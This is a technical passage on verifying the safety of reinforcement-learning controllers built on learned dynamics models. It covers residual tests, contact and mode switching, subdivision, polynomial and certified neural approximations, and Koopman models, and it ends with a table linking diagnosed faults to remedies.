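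In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu learn formulas for the dynamics instead of using a local linearisation. They apply formal reachability analysis to these formulas and use the result to restrict the agent's actions. The formulas can follow curvature over a longer horizon, but the proof applies only to them, not to the physical system.

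### Verifying many steps of a neural model

A filter such as SPICE examines one state at a time while the agent is running. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, prove in advance that a policy is safe for K steps from every state in a starting region. Their dynamics model is a ReLU network, so K steps of the closed loop form one very deep network. A verifier can bound that network's outputs, but the bounds become looser as K grows.

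They counter this by training the policy to be easy to verify. They start with a one-step proof and add steps gradually, keeping the earlier steps safe with a stored set of regions that came close to failing. To save computer memory, they verify a long horizon in segments, using the bounds from one segment as the starting box for the next. They also divide the starting region into cells and train additional policies for the cells where the proof fails.

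| Simulated task | Steps verified | Best of five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 |

The policies also stayed safe for entire 500-step episodes in tests with ten million sampled starts. This is good evidence that they are safe for longer than the proofs cover, but safety is certain for every start only during the verified steps. In lane following, the extra certainty reduced the average reward to 214, compared with 320 to 383 for the other methods. On most of the remaining tasks, the reward was similar to that of the other methods.

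Wu and colleagues describe finite-horizon safety as clearly weaker than an invariant set but more practical to obtain. They also assume that the neural model is the true system. To transfer the proof to a physical system, an analyst would have to add the accumulated model error at every step. With L = 1.2, the bound after 50 steps is about 45,000ε, so an error of one millionth per step could grow to 0.045. The proof would transfer much more easily if the closed loop contracted.

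More recent methods extend this approach to larger systems and other kinds of input. Like Wu and colleagues, Shen and Chou train networks to be easy to verify by penalising large enclosures. They apply their method to systems with up to 72 dimensions and to a real robot pushing an object, and compute the enclosures fast enough to use them while planning. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) considers policies that act on camera images. It aims for K-step safety with high probability over randomly drawn starting states. This is weaker than safety from every starting state, but easier to establish for such complex inputs.

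### What happens between the steps

A proof that covers every step can still miss a collision that happens between steps. In the wall example, the vehicle moves from 0.90 to 0.99 in one step. If a thin barrier stood between 0.94 and 0.96, both recorded positions would be safe, but the vehicle would have driven through the barrier. Even a perfectly accurate discrete-time model would not reveal this collision.

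For systems with a continuous-time model, Shen and Chou account for motion between samples. They hold the action constant between controller updates, as a digital controller does, and compute an enclosure for the entire path during that interval. Without such a model, a speed limit can be used instead. A vehicle that never exceeds a speed of 0.9 and has its position recorded every 0.1 time units is always within 0.045 of a recorded position. If every recorded position lies outside a barrier widened by 0.045 on each side, the vehicle cannot hit the original barrier between samples. The speed limit has to come from physics or more frequent measurements, because transitions recorded at the original rate show only the average speed over each step.

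## Detecting that the model is too coarse and choosing a finer one

A collision that happens between two samples may not appear in the log, but most other faults of a linear model do. Four tests can reveal them, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort. Each test can refute a specific claim, such as an error bound or the safety claim itself. Passing all four does not prove that these claims hold for every state, because each test uses a finite number of transitions.

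### Test 1: residuals at several radii

One can fit the linear model to transitions within a wide radius of the reference state, note the largest residual, then halve the radius and repeat. If the largest residual is proportional to some power of the radius, a log-log plot of the residual against the radius is a straight line whose slope is that power.

The table shows the largest residuals for three loops, given plenty of noise-free transitions spread evenly around zero. The curved loop is the running example. The kinked loop has a slope of 0.5 for negative states and 0.9 for positive ones. The loop with a jump maps x to 0.5x when x is negative and to 0.5x + 0.3 otherwise.

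| Radius | Curved loop | Kinked loop | Loop with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.0053 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.021 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.085 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Doubling the radius quadruples the residual for the curved loop (slope 2), doubles it for the kinked loop (slope 1), and leaves it unchanged for the jump (slope 0). The pendulum would give a slope of 3 at its upright position, because its second derivatives vanish there.

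A wrong Jacobian also produces a slope of 1. If the analyst keeps the model 0.6x for the running example without refitting it at each radius, the largest residual is 0.1r + 0.2r², and the first term dominates at small radii. Refitting at every radius removes this error but not the error from a kink, since no single line can match the slopes on both sides.

A slope of 0 can come from a jump, noise or a hidden variable. Repeating the same state and action several times helps tell them apart. With a jump, the next state is the same every time, whereas noise and hidden variables make it vary. If earlier states or actions predict the residuals, the cause is probably a hidden variable or a delay. A jump also makes the fitted slope grow as the neighbourhood shrinks, from 2.75 at radius 0.1 to 23 at radius 0.01 in the example above.

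Log-log plots of residual against radius usually bend when the data are real. The residual bound that Abuduweili and Liu use, (L/2)r² + ε, is nearly flat at small radii, where noise dominates, and approaches slope 2 at large ones. The two terms are equal at r = √(2ε/L), which is 0.22 for L = 0.4 and ε = 0.01. Shrinking the neighbourhood much below this radius gains little accuracy and makes the linear model's fitted slope noisier. If there is a contact or a switch some distance from the reference state, the residual rises abruptly once the neighbourhood is large enough to include it.

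Comparisons of the largest residual across radii should use the same number of transitions at each radius. With Gaussian noise, the largest of 100 residuals is typically about 2.8 standard deviations and the largest of 10,000 is about 4, so a wide neighbourhood with more data appears to fit worse even if the dynamics are exactly linear.

If a residual at distance d from the linearization point exceeds (L/2)d² + ε by more than the estimation error can explain, then the claimed curvature bound L or noise bound ε is too small. A slope of 2 on a log-log plot of residual against distance doesn't prove that L is large enough between the samples.

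### Test 2: error against the margin

The next step is to compare the error with the certificate's margin. In the running example, the linear model maps 3 to 1.5, so a proof that the next state stays within the limit holds only if the error at 3 is at most 1.5. The measured error is 1.8, so the proof fails.

At −3 the error is again 1.8 and the margin 1.5, but the true next state is 0.3, which is safe. An error larger than the margin invalidates the proof, but the safety claim may still be true because the error may push the system in a harmless direction.

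The result also depends on whether the analyst uses a measured error or an upper bound. Suppose the largest measured error is 0.4, the margin is 1.5, and a cautious curvature bound allows an error of 4.5. The test is then inconclusive, and a tighter bound may help more than a finer model. If a valid upper bound is below the margin, the certificate holds.

### Test 3: rollouts the model has not seen

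The analyst should hold out whole runs, not individual transitions, since neighbouring transitions in a run are often almost identical. The model starts from the first state of a held-out run and predicts k steps without correction. The runs must come from the policy under assessment.

A large gap between predicted and actual motion does not always mean the model is poor. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) gives the example of a block that lands on one corner and tips left or right depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass is. If the centre of mass is almost directly above the corner, a tiny error in the starting angle can make even a perfect model predict the wrong final position.

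A fair test therefore compares the observed gap with the growth that the error bound allows. If an analyst claims a one-step error of at most 0.01 and a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, the gap cannot exceed 0.1. A held-out run with a gap of 0.15 shows that at least one of those numbers is wrong, but not which one.

As with the Koopman controllers, a model that predicts well can still produce an unstable controller. On two systems with double pendulums, Abuduweili and Liu's neural model predicted better than their standard Koopman models, but only one of the 20 controllers built on it was stable near the target.

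### Test 4: searching for a violation

The most direct test is falsification, the search for a state from which the system violates the safety claim. The search should use the real system or the best available simulator, because a violation in the linear model may not occur in the real system. One confirmed violation refutes the claim, but a local search can easily miss violations that exist.

In the running example, an optimiser might look for the largest next state between −3 and 3 by following the slope of g uphill. From −2 it moves to −3, where the next state is 0.3, and stops. It finds the violation at 3 only if it starts above −1.25, so about 29% of random starts miss it.

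A gradient search can also miss violations of a learned certificate. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, the baseline method used a gradient search to find violations and called an exhaustive verifier when the search had found none for a while. On a robot arm with six state variables, the baseline needed nine verifier calls on average. Most of the calls before the last one presumably found violations that the search had missed.

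The paper's own method uses decision trees to map whole regions of violations. On the arm, this raised the share of truly safe states that were certified from 49% to 70%. On a cart-pole it made no real difference, perhaps because the regions were boxes and the boundary was curved.

Unsafe states can also occupy a very small part of the state space. Sadraddini and colleagues studied neural controllers for a pendulum next to a wall and found a thin strip of unsafe states inside a large safe region. Random tests would rarely land in such a strip, but a small disturbance could push the pendulum into it.

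### When a smaller neighbourhood does not help

For a smooth system, shrinking the neighbourhood eventually makes the linear model accurate. This fails if the reference state lies on a boundary between different dynamics, or if the recorded state leaves out something that affects the next state.

**Contact.** Separated bodies exert no contact force on each other, and surfaces slide only once friction reaches its limit (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026, *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*). The dynamics therefore change whenever a contact begins, ends or starts to slip.

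The wall in the example of Sadraddini and colleagues is at 0.1 radians. The next velocity includes 0.1 times the angle in free motion, and −9.9 times the angle plus 1 in contact. Both formulas give the same velocity at the wall, but their slopes differ, so the map has a kink there. A line fitted to data spread evenly around the wall has an angle coefficient of −4.9 regardless of the data's radius, which is wrong by 5 on both sides.

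An impact can cause a jump. Suppose a ball falls at 1 metre per second towards a floor that absorbs the impact, and the time step is 10 milliseconds. Ignoring gravity, a ball 9.9 millimetres above the floor has stopped by the next step, while one at 10.1 millimetres is still moving at full speed. Any range of heights around 10 millimetres, however small, contains both outcomes.

Simulators often soften contacts, which turns the jump into a steep slope. The derivative then exists, but the curvature is so large that a linear model is accurate only in a very small neighbourhood. To measure how contact stiffness affects learned models, Parmar and colleagues trained 100 models of a mass falling onto springy ground at each of two stiffness levels. The mean squared error against the true dynamics was 413% higher for the stiffer ground, even though they tuned the training carefully.

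They also simulated a tumbling cube, using up to 10,000 trajectories per stiffness level. On the softest ground, enough data closed the gap between training and test error, but on stiff ground a gap remained. For long-term prediction, the stiffest setting was 100 times less data-efficient. Real contacts are probably harder still, because even in that setting a cube with 100-millimetre sides sank 12 millimetres into the floor.

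Differentiable simulators, which return derivatives along with the next state, have the same problem. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) reports that gradient errors in spring-like contact models grow with stiffness, contact speed and time step length. A shorter time step may therefore help where a smaller neighbourhood does not. The paper also notes that the contact gradient is zero when objects do not touch, so the local model for a hand one centimetre from a cup predicts that moving the hand will never move the cup. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) reports that gradients also vary widely across contact events as the simulated stiffness approaches realistic values.

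Gradient estimates can have low variance and still be badly wrong, a problem that *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) calls "empirical bias". Suppose the next state rises from 0 to 1 over a ramp 0.001 wide, and an analyst averages the derivative at 100 random states from an interval of width 1 containing the ramp. The correct average is 1. But about 90% of the time no sample lands on the ramp, so every sampled derivative is zero, and the estimate and its sample variance are zero too.

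The shape of the neighbourhood sometimes matters more than its size. In *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region*, Suh, Pang and colleagues (2025) consider a ball touching the left side of a box. Moving the ball right pushes the box and moving it left has no effect, but a linear model predicts that the ball can also pull the box. They exclude most of these false predictions by restricting the neighbourhood to changes for which the predicted contact force still pushes.

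Suh and colleagues also had two balls squeeze a box from both sides and sampled 2,000 small changes to the commands. The force conditions ruled out many changes when the squeeze was light and none when it was firm. Moving the reference point away from the boundary can therefore make a whole neighbourhood usable. But they designed the method for planning, and the force conditions do not bound the model's error.

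**Switching modes.** Suppose a heater turns on at 18 degrees and off at 22. At 20 degrees, the room may be warming by 0.5 degrees per minute or cooling by 0.3, depending on which threshold it crossed last. A single model fitted to equal numbers of both cases predicts warming of 0.1 degrees per minute, which is always off by 0.4, no matter how close to 20 degrees the data are. Recording whether the heater is on solves the problem, because each mode can then be fitted with its own simple model.

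**Delays.** Suppose an action takes effect one step late, so that near zero the lane example becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ₋₁

A designer who doesn't know about the delay might choose u = −1.05x, expecting each step to multiply the deviation by 0.05, but in the real loop the deviation oscillates and grows by about 2.5% per step. If the logged actions vary randomly between −0.5 and 0.5, a regression on the current state and action leaves residuals of up to 0.5 at every radius. Adding the previous action to the state makes the model exact.

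If the delay is known, the controller can predict ahead. The simulated racing car in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* had a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. Its safety filter used the steering command already sent to predict the car's state, then checked the certificate at that predicted state. The car had no collisions in five runs with the filter, compared with five collisions without it and four with the backup controller alone. Five runs are too few to estimate a low failure rate.

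**Unobserved state.** If a log records a vehicle's position but not its velocity, a vehicle at 0.5 might move to 0.59 or 0.41, depending on its direction. Restricting the data to positions very close to 0.5 does not reduce this uncertainty. Adding the previous position usually removes it, because the difference between the two positions indicates the velocity.

A longer history can also help if the measurements are noisy. In the cube experiments of Parmar and colleagues, the best networks used the last 16 recorded states. The cube had no hidden state, so the history probably helped by averaging out measurement noise. But history cannot recover a quantity that has not yet affected the measurements. For example, a robot that has just picked up a box of unknown weight has to move it before the weight can be estimated from the data.

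### Subdivision

If the problem is curvature, the simplest remedy is to divide the region into cells and linearise separately in each. Halving the width of every cell along each of the d dimensions cuts the bound on the curvature error to a quarter but multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ.

In the running example, the cell from 1 to 2 has its centre at 1.5. The linearisation at that point predicts a next state of 1.2 and has a slope of 1.1, so its predictions over the cell range from 0.65 to 1.75. The remainder is between 0 and 0.05, so every next state is between 0.65 and 1.8, and the cell passes a check against the limit of 3.

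For the cell from 2 to 3, linearised at 2.5, the same calculation gives 1.75 to 3.3, so the analyst flags the cell. Splitting it in half gives about 1.79 to 2.5 for the lower half, which passes, and 2.49 to 3.3 for the upper half, which does not. Further splitting narrows the flagged part to the states above about 2.82. These states actually break the limit in one step, so splitting cannot clear them.

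Subdivision gives a guarantee for every state in the cells that pass, as long as the curvature bound is valid in each. The computation is modest in two or three dimensions, but reducing the error a hundredfold requires cells a tenth as wide, which in six dimensions means a million times as many cells. Splitting only the cells that fail, and only along the direction that causes most of the error, can greatly reduce this number, but it helps little if the dynamics are strongly curved in every direction.

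### Piecewise-linear and mixture models

At a contact or a switch, the cell edges should follow the physical boundary. A piecewise-linear model has a separate linear map for each mode and a rule for choosing the map at each state. The pendulum-and-wall example needs only two maps. With a ReLU policy, the closed loop is still piecewise linear, and it has at most as many pieces as the number of pieces in the dynamics times the number in the policy.

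Sadraddini and colleagues turn such a model into a map of safe and unsafe states. Their algorithm picks an unclassified state and simulates forward until the trajectory reaches the goal, breaks a constraint or enters a region it has already classified. It then widens the trajectory into a sequence of polytopes (regions with flat sides), each inside a single piece of the model. All states in the first polytope have the same outcome as the state it picked. Under mild assumptions, the algorithm eventually covers almost every state that reaches the goal or breaks a constraint.

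For the largest neural controller tested, each polytope sequence took less than 0.1 seconds to compute on average. But the networks had only a few ReLU units per layer. Larger networks have smaller affine pieces, so the algorithm needs many more polytopes to cover the same region.

A piecewise-linear model fitted from data also needs an accurate boundary. If the analyst places the wall at 0.101 radians instead of 0.1, the error in the next velocity is at most 0.01, because the map is continuous. If the map jumps at the boundary, the same mistake leaves a thin strip of states where the error is as large as the jump.

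Mixture models, such as the Gaussian mixtures that Levine and colleagues used as priors, let the pieces overlap. This makes them easier to fit but blends the maps near a boundary. Weighting the maps on the two sides of the pendulum's wall equally gives the coefficient −4.9 again. A mixture can predict well, but it doesn't come with an error bound.

In *ContactNets*, Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) learn smooth functions for the distance between two bodies and for how motion changes the contact, then use the laws of contact to determine the forces. Those laws produce the discontinuity, so the network doesn't have to fit it directly. Their method learned to predict realistic impacts and sticking from 60 seconds of real data, but realistic predictions don't provide an error bound.

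### Polynomials with a bounded remainder

When the curvature is smooth, adding higher-order terms can be more efficient than adding cells. A quadratic model fits the running example exactly. For other systems, if M bounds the third derivatives, the remainder of a quadratic expansion within radius r is at most (M/6)r³, so halving the radius reduces this bound eightfold. However, a quadratic model requires estimating more coefficients. With 12 state and action variables in total, it has 91 per output, compared with 13 for a linear model with an offset.

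A Taylor model consists of a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) use one to approximate a neural network controller. They fit a polynomial to samples of the controller's output, then use an optimisation program to bound the polynomial's distance from the controller over a box of states. Because the network is known, the bound holds for every state in the box, not only the samples.

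Keeping the relationship between variables makes the sets tighter, as in Shen and Chou's enclosures. For states between 0.4 and 0.6, the policy −0.6x gives actions between −0.36 and −0.24. Adding this interval to 1.1x gives a range 0.34 wide, while the exact combination, 0.5x, gives a range only 0.1 wide. On a benchmark with four state variables, the interval method failed after two control steps, while the polynomial method gave tight sets for 20 steps and beyond. Dutta and colleagues tested the polynomial method on systems with 2 to 17 state variables.

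However, higher-order terms do not remove the error caused by kinks. Dutta and colleagues give the quadratic polynomial for a box 0.1 wide in each of the four variables. Its linear coefficients are between about 0.5 and 2.1 in size, and its quadratic coefficients are all below 0.001, but the error interval is still ±0.018. Much of that error probably comes from the kinks of the ReLU network or slack in the bound, so a linear model would have had a similar interval and worked nearly as well there.

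A polynomial fitted to logged transitions has no such guarantee unless the analyst can also bound the third derivatives or otherwise bound how much the dynamics can vary between samples.

### Neural models with certified linear bounds

A neural model can follow complicated curvature over a wide region, but its error between samples is hard to bound. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, use local linear models to bound it:

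1. Train a ReLU network N to approximate a known function f, and choose a tolerance ε.
2. Divide the region into boxes. In each box, replace f with its linearisation at the centre plus an interval for the remainder.
3. Use a network verifier to prove that N stays within ε of every function value this allows.
4. If the interval is too wide, or the verifier finds an apparent violation that disappears when checked against f itself, split the box and try again. If the violation is real, record it.

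N is within ε of f at every state in a box that passes. Any safety proof for N that allows for disturbances of up to ε then also holds for f.

The benchmarks included a water tank with one state variable, a jet engine with two and a steam governor with three. Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with dReal, the solver that Hu and colleagues used, and limited dReal to one hour.

| System | Network | Linear-bound method | dReal |
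|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | One layer of 12 neurons | 1.0 s | 0.02 s |
| Water tank | Three layers of 64 | 3.1 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | Three layers of 64 | 47 s | Over one hour |
| Steam governor | Three layers of 64 | 160 s | Over one hour |
| Nonlinear oscillator | Three layers of 64 | 4.8 s | 235 s |

For the larger water-tank network, the linear-bound method was about 150 times faster than dReal. It certified all nine of the larger networks, each in under 200 seconds, while dReal finished only two. dReal was faster for some very small networks.

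Harder problems require much more computation. Mathiesen and colleagues also compared two networks for the Lorenz system, one with 4.2 million parameters and a compressed version with about 67,000. Proving that the networks differed by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes, although the system has just three state variables. Mathiesen and colleagues say the main limitation is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with dimension.

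In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to the certificate. A control barrier function defines a set that the system can stay inside if it takes suitable actions. Here the function is a neural network, and checking it involves the network's gradient as well as its value. They bound the value, the gradient and the known dynamics with linear functions on small cells, and split the cells where the result is inconclusive. This method scales to larger networks than earlier verification with solvers like dReal.

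### Lifted linear models

The lifted, or Koopman, models described earlier work well only if the extra coordinates also evolve almost linearly. In the running example, the vector z = (x, x²) makes the next x an exact linear function of z. The next x² is the problem, because

(0.5x + 0.2x²)² = 0.25x² + 0.2x³ + 0.04x⁴

The model would also need coordinates for x³ and x⁴, which would require even higher powers. Suppose the analyst stops at x² and drops the last two terms. From 2.6, the model's first prediction of x is exactly right, at 2.652. Its second prediction is 1.66, but the true state is 2.73. One-step residuals in x are zero at every radius, so the analyst can detect the error only with the comparison over several steps, not with the first test.

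Proving that the state converges to the target requires an error bound that shrinks as the state approaches it. Suppose a loop halves the deviation from the target at each step, with an additional error of up to 0.1. This guarantees only that the state ends up within about 0.2 of the target. If the error is instead at most 0.1 times the deviation, the deviation shrinks by at least 40% per step and the state converges. Abduweili and Liu cite work by Shang and colleagues that proves local stability for lifted models when the one-step error is small enough in proportion to the deviation.

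Abuduweili and Liu prove a related result for the Jacobians. If the latent loop is stable and the first-order mismatch between the model and the system is less than the loop's stability radius (allowing complex perturbations), the real target is also stable.

Lifted models are attractive because planning with them is fast. Abuduweili and Liu's lifted model swung up a cart-pole in 88% of trials when given 0.25 milliseconds to plan each action. The local linear fit succeeded in 8%, and a neural model could not finish its calculations in time. But the lifted model was not purely linear, because it let the effect of an action vary with the state. In a separate test of the planner without a balancing controller, the success rate was 95% with this variation and 6% without it.

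A low average error does not bound the error uniformly. Mathiesen and colleagues checked a Koopman network that predicts 50 steps of a simple system with a mean squared error of 0.002. In about an hour, their method certified an error of at most 0.1 on 97.2% of the region, but it also found 1,955 counterexamples to that bound. The certified part is still useful if the system starts there.

### From the finer model to the real system

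Verifying a finer model proves something only about that model. Mathiesen and colleagues' Lorenz proof shows that a small network is close to a large one, but the large network learned the dynamics from trajectories, and the proof doesn't bound that network's distance from the Lorenz system. Similarly, the safety theorem in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* assumes that the learned model of the loop under the backup controller equals the true dynamics throughout the certified set. The paper suggests that an extra margin could account for the difference.

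The certificate's margin has to cover the sum of the errors. If a network is within 0.01 of a formula, and the formula is within 0.1 of the physical system, the margin must be at least 0.11. Verifying the network ten times more precisely reduces the total only to 0.101. Beyond that point, effort is better spent measuring the real system than refining the model.

This step is still necessary when using a simulator. Beker and colleagues point out that some common simplifications of contact make simulated objects lift off or creep in ways that real objects do not. A model that matches such a simulator perfectly will reproduce those errors.

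Most remedies fix only one kind of fault, so the diagnosis should come first:

| Diagnosed cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curvature | Residual slope of 2 or more | Smaller cells or a polynomial; in low dimensions, a certified neural model |
| Wrong Jacobian | Slope 1 that disappears after refitting | Balanced data around the reference point, with actions that vary independently |
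| Kink from contact or an action limit | Slope 1 that remains after refitting | A separate linear model on each side |
| Jump from an impact or a switch | Slope 0, with the same result on every repeat | Separate modes and a bound on the boundary's position |
| Noise | Slope 0, with residuals that the past does not predict | More data for the fit and a noise allowance in the certificate |
| Delay or hidden state | Slope 0, with residuals that the past predicts | Past actions and measurements added to the state |
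| Loose error bound | Measured errors far below the bound | A tighter bound or a better distance measure |
| Lifted coordinates that do not close | Accurate first step, poor later steps | More coordinates, or encoding the real state again at every step |
| Analysis that looks too few steps ahead | Every one-step check passes, but a rollout fails | An invariant set or a longer horizon |
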